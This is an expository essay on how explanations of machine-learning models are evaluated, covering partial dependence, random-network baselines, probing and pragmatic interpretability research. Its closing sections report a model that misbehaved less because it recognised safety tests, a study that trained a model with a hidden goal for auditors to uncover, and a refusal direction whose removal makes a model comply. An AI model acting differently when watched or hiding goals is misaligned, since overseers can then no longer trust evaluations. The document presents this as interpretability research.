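Functions that share a summary may then differ in any way, as long as the answer to the question is the same for all of them. Barbiero and colleagues require something similar of concepts, with the model's output in place of the answer. Requiring only the same answer is a weaker condition than Rudin's demand for perfect fidelity, which would be necessary only if the question were "What is the whole function?"

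Sullivan proposes a practical test along these lines, which she calls elimination. If an explanation treats certain inputs as irrelevant to a decision, removing them should leave the decision unchanged. Interpreting the flat curve of $x_1x_2$ to mean that $x_1$ is irrelevant would fail this test, because changing $x_1$ always reverses the output. An anchor passes by definition, since it fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the test to LIME or SHAP, but she concluded from their other weaknesses that they probably do not pass it reliably.

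Few summaries answer a question exactly, so users need to know how far off the answer may be, and in which cases. Scientists who study the climate or bat evolution can compare their models only with limited observations. But an analyst with access to a trained model can run it as often as time and computing power allow, so they have less excuse for not measuring the error.

The error measured also has to be the relevant one. Sullivan cites tests in which the best explanation method's outputs matched the black box's about 85% of the time, but that figure does not measure whether the explanation identified the right inputs.

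#### A curve that passes and a curve that fails

A simulation by Molnar and colleagues contains an example of each. Apart from some random noise, the outcome follows the formula

$$y = 3x_1-6x_2+12x_2\cdot[x_3\ge 0]$$

where the bracket is 1 if $x_3$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and all three inputs vary evenly between −1 and 1. They trained a random forest on 1,000 cases and drew its partial dependence curves.

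Suppose an analyst wants to know how the prediction for a single case would change if one input increased. The formula's partial dependence curve for $x_1$ has a slope of 3. Averaging discards the differences between cases, but every case has the same slope, so nothing relevant is lost. To check this in the forest, the analyst can draw a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. All of these curves rose, with only small variations. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ therefore meets all three conditions.

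For $x_2$, the slope is −6 when $x_3$ is negative and 6 otherwise. Each happens half the time, so the average is

$$\tfrac12(-6)+\tfrac12(6)=0$$

and the partial dependence curve of the formula is flat. In the forest it was nearly flat too. If $x_2$ increases by half a unit, an analyst who relies on the curve expects no change, whereas the outcome under the formula changes by 3 in one direction or the other. The averaging has discarded exactly what the question was about. The separate curves reveal the problem, because some rise steeply and others fall.

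The same flat curve is acceptable for answering a different question. It correctly shows a planner that the average prediction would not change if $x_2$ increased by the same amount in every case. Judging a summary acceptable or unacceptable therefore requires stating the question it is meant to answer.

When the question is about the world rather than one model, the error includes variation from training. In another simulation, Molnar and colleagues used an input that had no effect on the outcome, but with only 100 training cases, a single curve could still suggest an effect. They recommend training the model several times and checking how much the curves vary.

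The conditions are too strict for a scientist who only wants ideas. Klein and colleagues did not need to know in advance what their explanations would reveal about diabetes, because they tested the ideas afterwards. The conditions are also not sufficient for an explanation given to the public. Sullivan points out that physicists know where the ideal gas law is false, while most people who receive an explanation of a model don't know what the explanation leaves out. A bank that gives people such an explanation would have to tell them what is missing.

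### Whether readable models escape the problem

The loss of information between a model and its explanation is often avoidable, because someone who can read a model directly does not need to recover it from a summary. Even partial dependence loses very little if the analyst knows that the model is a generalised additive model, since the curves then determine the whole function up to a constant. Rudin reports that in her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more. Molnar and colleagues, who have developed many post-hoc methods, likewise advise analysts to start with simple models and use a complex one only if it predicts substantially better.

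Even when a model is readable, information is still lost between the data and the model. Often several models fit the same data about equally well but lead to different interpretations. *Methods Overview* calls this the Rashomon effect, after a film that tells four incompatible versions of a murder. For example, when the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1-2x_2$ make identical predictions, and all three are easy to read. Someone who reads the first knows exactly how it works, but cannot conclude that $x_2$ is unrelated to the outcome, since another training run might have produced the model $x_2$ instead.

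*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. If two features are interchangeable, some good models rely more on the first and others rely more on the second. A complete ranking has to put one of them ahead. If it keeps the same order for all the models, it is unfaithful to some of them, and if it follows each model, it is unstable.

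The proof also applies to readable models. The LASSO, the usual way to obtain a sparse linear model, is one of the worst cases. It tends to keep one of two correlated inputs and give the other a weight of zero, so the ratio of their importance is infinite. The resulting formula is short, but it does not show that the omitted input would have worked as well. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting a tie when two inputs are interchangeable. The averaged ranking is stable but no longer complete, and it describes the group of models instead of the one a bank would use.

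Allen and colleagues recommend a related check of whether different types of model lead to the same interpretation. This is difficult to do by reading the models, because the weights of a linear model and the splits of a decision tree have no common scale. Permutation importance provides one by measuring the increase in error in the same way for both. A researcher who wants to know what all the good models have in common may therefore need a post-hoc summary even if each one is readable.

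## Testing claims without an agreed definition

Even without an agreed definition of interpretability, researchers fairly often discover that an explanation is wrong, using tests that each settle one claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted such tests into three kinds in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that most researchers until then had assumed they would know interpretability when they saw it.

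### Real tasks, simpler tasks and stand-ins

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain things in terms that people understand, but they admit that nobody has a formal definition of explanation. Like Lipton, they think people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. Uncertainty alone doesn't create this need, because engineers can calculate how far off an estimate of a missile's position may be.

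| Kind of evaluation | What the researcher does | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses | The explanations help with this task | Whether they are faithful, and whether they help elsewhere |
| Human-grounded | Gives people, often without special training, a simpler task | People can use, or at least like, such explanations | Whether the benefit carries over to real work |
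| Functionally grounded | Computes a stand-in, such as the number of leaves in a tree | The method does well on the stand-in | Whether the stand-in matters to anyone |

Testing an explanation on real tasks gives the best evidence that it is useful, but weaker evidence that it is correct. Suppose that loan officers who check a model's decisions catch 40% of its errors without explanations and 55% with them. The explanations may have helped only by making the officers spend longer on each case. To find out, a researcher could give another group explanations that belong to different applicants. If that group also catches 55%, the content of the explanations made no difference. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a comparison with explanations written by people, which measures how good the method is but doesn't rule out the effect of the extra time.

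Some simpler tasks reveal more than others. A researcher who asks people which of two explanations they prefer learns only how convincing the explanations look. Asking people to predict the model's output, or to say what would change it, is more informative because their answers can be wrong.

Stand-ins cost little to use, but they depend on earlier experiments. A smaller tree is progress only if someone has shown that people find smaller trees easier to use, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend stand-ins mainly for types of model that people have already tested. Stand-ins are also hard to compare between methods, since nobody knows whether five weights are simpler than five typical examples.

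Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that enough tests would eventually clarify what interpretability means. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's measured success in each cell. Researchers could then use statistical analysis to find which tasks need similar explanations. A nurse at a bedside and a moderator on a social network might need similar ones because both must judge a single case quickly, while a geneticist can study a model for days. Filling in the table would take a lot of work, because every cell needs its own experiment. But researchers could start testing before they had a definition, the reverse of the order critics want.

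### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

A false explanation can still seem clear and helpful. One way to catch such explanations is to apply the method that produced them to a system that has nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment of this kind. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content.

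The cause was a statistical oversight. The analysis tests each of a scan's many small volumes separately. If researchers test 1,000 volumes with no real activity and accept results with a p-value below 0.05, they should expect about 50 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00005.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The obvious test subject is a neural network with random weights, which has not learned anything. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of such networks with several kinds of method:

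- **Saliency maps.** The forerunner of this work was *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues showed that a map can still look plausible after the network's weights have been randomised.
- **Probes.** Two studies from 2018 and 2019 recovered information with high accuracy from randomised representations of text.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, the type of network used for language models.
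- **Circuits.** A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly carries out a task. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, including for random networks.
- **Causal abstraction.** This method checks whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that existing versions can, in general, produce explanations of random networks.

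A saliency map can look right even when the network's weights are meaningless. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's value by the rate at which the output changes with that pixel. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so their product is 0 whatever the weights are. The map therefore traces the shape of the digit even if the network cannot distinguish a 3 from an 8.

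#### Probing trained and random networks

In the paper's first, deliberately easy case, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised version of BERT, a language model, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. They found many "significant" correlations because they left out the correction for multiple tests, as in the original salmon study. More surprisingly, a simple probe predicted the label from the random activations with better than chance accuracy.

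They then ran three larger experiments. In each, they trained probes on the layers of a trained network and on 100 randomised versions of it, and tested every probe on held-out examples.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with random versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | BERT | Much better in every layer | No detectable difference in any layer |
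| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Better | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Much better | Clearly better by the final layers |

To compare the networks, the researchers counted how many of the $B$ random versions did at least as well as the trained one:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random versions that do at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If 7 of 100 random versions match the trained network, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The smallest possible value with 100 versions is 1/101. With 20 versions it is 1/21, which is still below 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

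Probes work on random networks because much of the information is already in the words. A random network still turns "dreadful" and "delightful" into different lists of numbers, and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which list goes with which label. In the experiment on places, the researchers kept the trained representations of single words and randomised only the layers above them. The probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in location using the word representations alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the 45%, and by the end the trained network was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the random ones.

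The probes did find information about sentiment in BERT, so the result for film reviews undermines only the stronger claim that BERT's training put it there. That claim might still hold up in a larger experiment, since this one used 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. The right comparison depends on the question. Randomising only the layers, as in the experiment on places, tests whether they add anything to the words, while randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference.

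### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with random networks "a low bar". A trained network can pass this test and still have several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning the evidence cannot determine which answer is right.

The paper's minimal example can also be applied to a bank. Let $X$ be 1 if an applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Two neurons, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the network refuses the loan if either neuron is 1. To find which neurons cause refusals, a researcher proposes a circuit, sets everything outside it to 0, and checks whether the decisions stay the same. Suppose 20% of applicants have missed a payment.

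| Proposed circuit | Wrong decisions in the ordinary test | Wrong decisions when the researcher forces $A$ to 1 | Wrong decisions when the researcher forces $B$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| $A$ only | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| $B$ only | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits pass the ordinary test perfectly: one with only neuron $A$, one with only neuron $B$, and one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between the first two, because $A$ and $B$ play identical roles. Forcing $A$ to 1 makes the real network refuse everyone. The circuit with only $B$ is unaffected by this change and still approves the 80% who have never missed a payment, so it fails this test. Only the circuit with both neurons passes every test.

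The paper generalises this into a definition of what an explanation has to do. An explanation $e$ is a simpler model that answers questions about the network, and its error is

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to }q,\ \text{answer from }e)\big]$$

where $\mu$ specifies which questions matter and how much, and $D$ measures the difference between two answers. The researcher also has to state which explanations are admissible, such as circuits or linear probes. Once these choices are fixed, finding the best explanation is an ordinary estimation problem. The paper asks researchers to report how well the best explanation fits, how much it varies between runs, whether others fit as well, and what happens on suitable random networks. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

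None of this requires a definition of "interpretability", and people with different aims can choose different questions. But a researcher can also choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper accepts this, provided researchers state their choice so that readers can see it. Its scheme excludes exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of what people understand. Excluding those studies is a large omission for a field that aims to help people understand models. A circuit could have no error and still contain more parts than anyone can follow, so the experiments with people that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe are still necessary.

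The scheme is consistent with Bordt and colleagues' view of explanations as statistics of a function if the questions concern only inputs and outputs. But a claim such as "this neuron causes refusals" also implies a prediction about what happens when someone changes the neuron, and researchers cannot test that prediction by observing only the network's ordinary behaviour.

### Three standards for four families of methods

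The three standards that Lee and colleagues set apply to any claim about a model. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could refute it, reproducible if it holds up across repeated runs and small changes, and predictive if it can be used to forecast what will happen under new conditions. None of the four families of methods they rated meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
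|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The table records the authors' judgement, not an experimental result, though some of the supporting evidence is concrete. Experts can correct the intermediate concepts in concept bottleneck models, and one study found that such corrections greatly improved a model that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays. But experts have to choose the concepts for each task, and the concepts often do not transfer, which makes predictions about new conditions difficult.

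The experiments with random networks suggest two reservations. First, probes get their only "yes" for reproducibility, but an artefact can also be perfectly reproducible, since probes for sentiment work on one random network after another. Second, whether a claim is falsifiable depends more on the claim than on the method. For example, a comparison with random networks could refute the probe claim "Training made this layer represent sentiment."

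Lee and colleagues also describe a claim that researchers tested in this way. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that models could often guess the answer in popular datasets from only one of the two sentences, which suggested that models trained on these datasets were taking a shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on this shortcut, even though it is available in the data.

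### Published explanations as a yardstick

Researchers have no stock of correct explanations to score new methods against. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used the nearest available substitute, explanations published by experts. They built an agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, that proposes hypotheses about parts of a network, runs experiments and revises its ideas. They gave it six circuits from earlier studies and asked what each part did. A second language model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

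The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go. Surprisingly, the agent's 6,382 experiments and other tool calls brought no consistent advantage, possibly because Claude already knew some answers. Haklay and colleagues found signs that it had memorised at least one of the published analyses and that it could guess others from superficial clues.

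Some of the published answers were also doubtful. An attention head is a component that controls how much each word draws on earlier words. Earlier researchers had described one in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it draws mainly on the word just before. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the published label would have lost marks even though it may have been right.

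The figure of 42% does not show that the label is false, because nobody had said how often a previous-token head must look at the previous word. The missing definition does prevent a test here, but researchers could fix the problem for this one label by choosing a threshold, or drop the label and report the percentage. Haklay and colleagues propose to avoid depending on published labels by evaluating descriptions on whether the components each description groups together are interchangeable in function.

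### From one model to others

Even a well-tested claim usually concerns one trained network, and it is unclear how far it applies to others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for generalizing from one model to another, and that researchers first have to say what it means for two networks to contain "the same" component. The components might do the same job, sit in the same place, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. A finding can hold across networks in some of these respects but not others.

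Trott tested two of them on heads that look at the previous word, this time with an exact measure. For one head and a passage of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words), the score is

$$\frac{a_2+a_3+\dots+a_n}{n-1}$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention that the head gives from token $i$ to the one before it. A head that always looks only at the previous token scores 1. Trott computed this for four sizes of Pythia model, each trained nine times from different random starting weights, at 16 points during training.

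Strong attention to the previous token appeared at a similar point in all four model sizes, after about 1,000 training steps, when the models had seen roughly 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. The location of the heads varied considerably more than the timing, so a claim such as "the previous-token head is in layer 3" may be true of one model and false of another that differs only in its starting weights.

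Larger models developed the pattern earlier and reached higher scores. Part of the difference in scores may come from the measure, because larger models have more heads and the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. The study is also an easy test of generalisation, since all the models have similar designs and learned from the same data. Trott adds that the score describes where a head attends, which is not enough to establish what the head does. Still, the claim covers many models and could have proved false, and testing it required a definition only of the thing being measured.

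### A natural science of formal objects

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call mechanistic interpretability a "strange science" because it uses the methods of natural science on objects that are both artificial and mathematical. While a physicist starts from observations and looks for equations, an interpretability researcher already has the equations, since every weight is known, and has to experiment to find out how the network works. Interpretability researchers can also repeat an experiment exactly and change any part of the network, which few other scientists can do.

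They define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations that it seeks. An explanation is valid, in their sense, if it meets four conditions:

- It is **model-level**: it concerns the network itself, without the software around it.
- It is **ontic**: it refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
- It is **causal-mechanistic**: it traces the steps from input to output without unexplained gaps.
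- It is **falsifiable**: some test could show that it is wrong.

A list of Shapley values fails these conditions because it contains no steps. LIME also fails, because its linear model is the kind of idealisation that Fleisher defends but the second condition excludes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place such methods in a different enterprise without calling them worthless. A "valid" explanation can also be false. A claim that researchers have tested and refuted was falsifiable, so it can still be an explanation of the right kind.

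They use a separate notion for correctness, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the activations in the network's successive layers. Matching outputs is not enough, because the two small networks above both compute $x_1x_2$ but have different hidden neurons, so a step-by-step account of one would be unfaithful to the other. In the example of the two neurons that copy a missed payment, this standard rules out the circuits with only one neuron, because they set the other neuron to 0 when it is 1 in the real network.

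Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has a single ideal explanation, given by its own internal structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to such views that even if one true explanation exists, researchers need evidence that singles it out. The two positions are closer than they look, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for people depends on what they already understand and how much precision they need. An engineer who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs an explanation that matches the network more closely than one who wants to adjust its tone. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether an explanation is good enough even if they agree on every measurement.

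Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise well. They consider the field hopeless without it. The principle is much harder to test than any of these explanations, because if researchers fail to understand a network, a believer can always answer that they need better concepts or more time. Many research programmes rest on a hope of this kind, but this field's individual claims can still be tested and found false.

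### Whether the field is pre-paradigmatic

People who find the field immature often call it "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of theories, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) summarises Kuhn's model of how a field develops. A new field has no paradigm at first. Once researchers settle on one, they use it to solve puzzles, which Kuhn calls normal science. Results that do not fit accumulate until there is a crisis, and eventually a new paradigm replaces the old one. The blog post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* adds Kuhn's view that research before the first paradigm is little more than gathering facts, mostly at random.

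Sharkey denies that mechanistic interpretability was ever in this state, because it inherited a paradigm from neuroscience. Neuroscientists already thought of networks as representing things, and they cooled or burned parts of the brain to see what stopped working, much as researchers now switch off parts of a model. On this account, the field has also had two smaller paradigms of its own. From about 2012, researchers looked for meaningful neurons, until they found too many that responded to unrelated things. From 2022 they turned to sparse autoencoders, and by 2025 that approach was in crisis too. One unsolved problem is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "feature", which is what sparse autoencoders are supposed to find.

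Sharkey concedes that the answer depends on where one places the field. As part of machine learning, it could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic, because its researchers still disagree with those in neighbouring areas about what counts as a fact or a contribution. The label fits interpretable machine learning as a whole even better, though it describes some of its parts poorly. Researchers who build small decision trees share a clear objective, but they have few standards in common with those who study attention heads or ask patients which explanation they prefer.

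The lack of a paradigm matters less for testing than it seems to, because Kuhn's term describes agreement among researchers. Two people who disagree about the purpose of the field can still run the same probe on a random network and get the same number. It is harder, though, to decide which results are important and what would count as understanding a network. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes a well-known thought experiment about applying neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. Disabling its parts one by one would not reveal how it works. This example exposes methods that miss what is there, so it complements the dead salmon example, which exposes methods that find something where there is nothing.

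### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers would rather judge explanations by what people can do with them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls research actionable if its insights guide actions that serve a goal outside interpretability. It considers how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. It also recommends comparisons with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the instructions to a language model or training the model further. In one benchmark, these alternatives often steered a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

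The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar position in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to making measurable progress on specific safety problems. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how closely and sparsely they reconstructed a network's activations, but it could not say what a better score meant in practice. It learned more from testing whether classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, as predicted. The prediction was largely false. The team says its new work is not mechanistic interpretability, and that "semantics are unimportant here".

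Their main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on existing safety tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and obtained a direction that seemed to represent awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stresses that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones. The researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

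#### Whether success shows that an explanation is true

Practical success is evidence for an explanation only if success would have been less likely had the explanation been false. In the language of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

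Suppose an explanation is as likely to be true as false, and a repair based on it works 90% of the time if the explanation is true. If the repair would still work 60% of the time if the explanation were false, its success raises the probability of the explanation only from 50% to 60%. If that figure were 5% instead of 60%, success would raise the probability to about 95%.

False ideas often lead to useful actions. In the nineteenth century, London built sewers partly to get rid of the foul air that many people blamed for disease. The sewers reduced cholera, but they did so by keeping sewage out of the drinking water.

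The same caution applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model may have misbehaved more because it no longer recognised the tests, or because the subtraction disturbed it in some other way. Google DeepMind calls telling these apart a core difficulty. One check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the first explanation loses its support, but it would still be useful to know that the original score of 0% was fragile.

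An explanation can also be true but useless to the person who receives it, so Orgad and colleagues list faithfulness and understandability as separate criteria. They do not define truth as usefulness, and they defend exploratory work that has no immediate application. The blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a sharper objection. Interpretability methods take extra effort, and if funders and reviewers compare them only with cheaper methods that ignore a model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever performed best in that comparison, whether or not it produced any understanding. This risk is real when the task rewards only a change in behaviour, but it is smaller when the task is to make a correct prediction, which Google DeepMind counts as a suitable test. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests,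 removing that direction should make the model comply.

Even if a prediction of this sort succeeds, the experiment shows only that refusal depends on the direction, not how the model decides what to refuse. Similarly, removing a radio's fuse silences it, although the fuse does not produce the music.

Some tests measure usefulness and truth together, because the researchers know the answer in advance. In a study by Marks and colleagues that Google DeepMind cites, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it without being told what it was. Molnar and colleagues found that evaluations of explanations lack a correct answer to compare with, and this design provides one. The answer is reliable only to the extent that the training instilled the intended goal, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that a model acquires by accident. Still,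 a team that names the wrong goal has failed the test, whichever definition of interpretability its members use.
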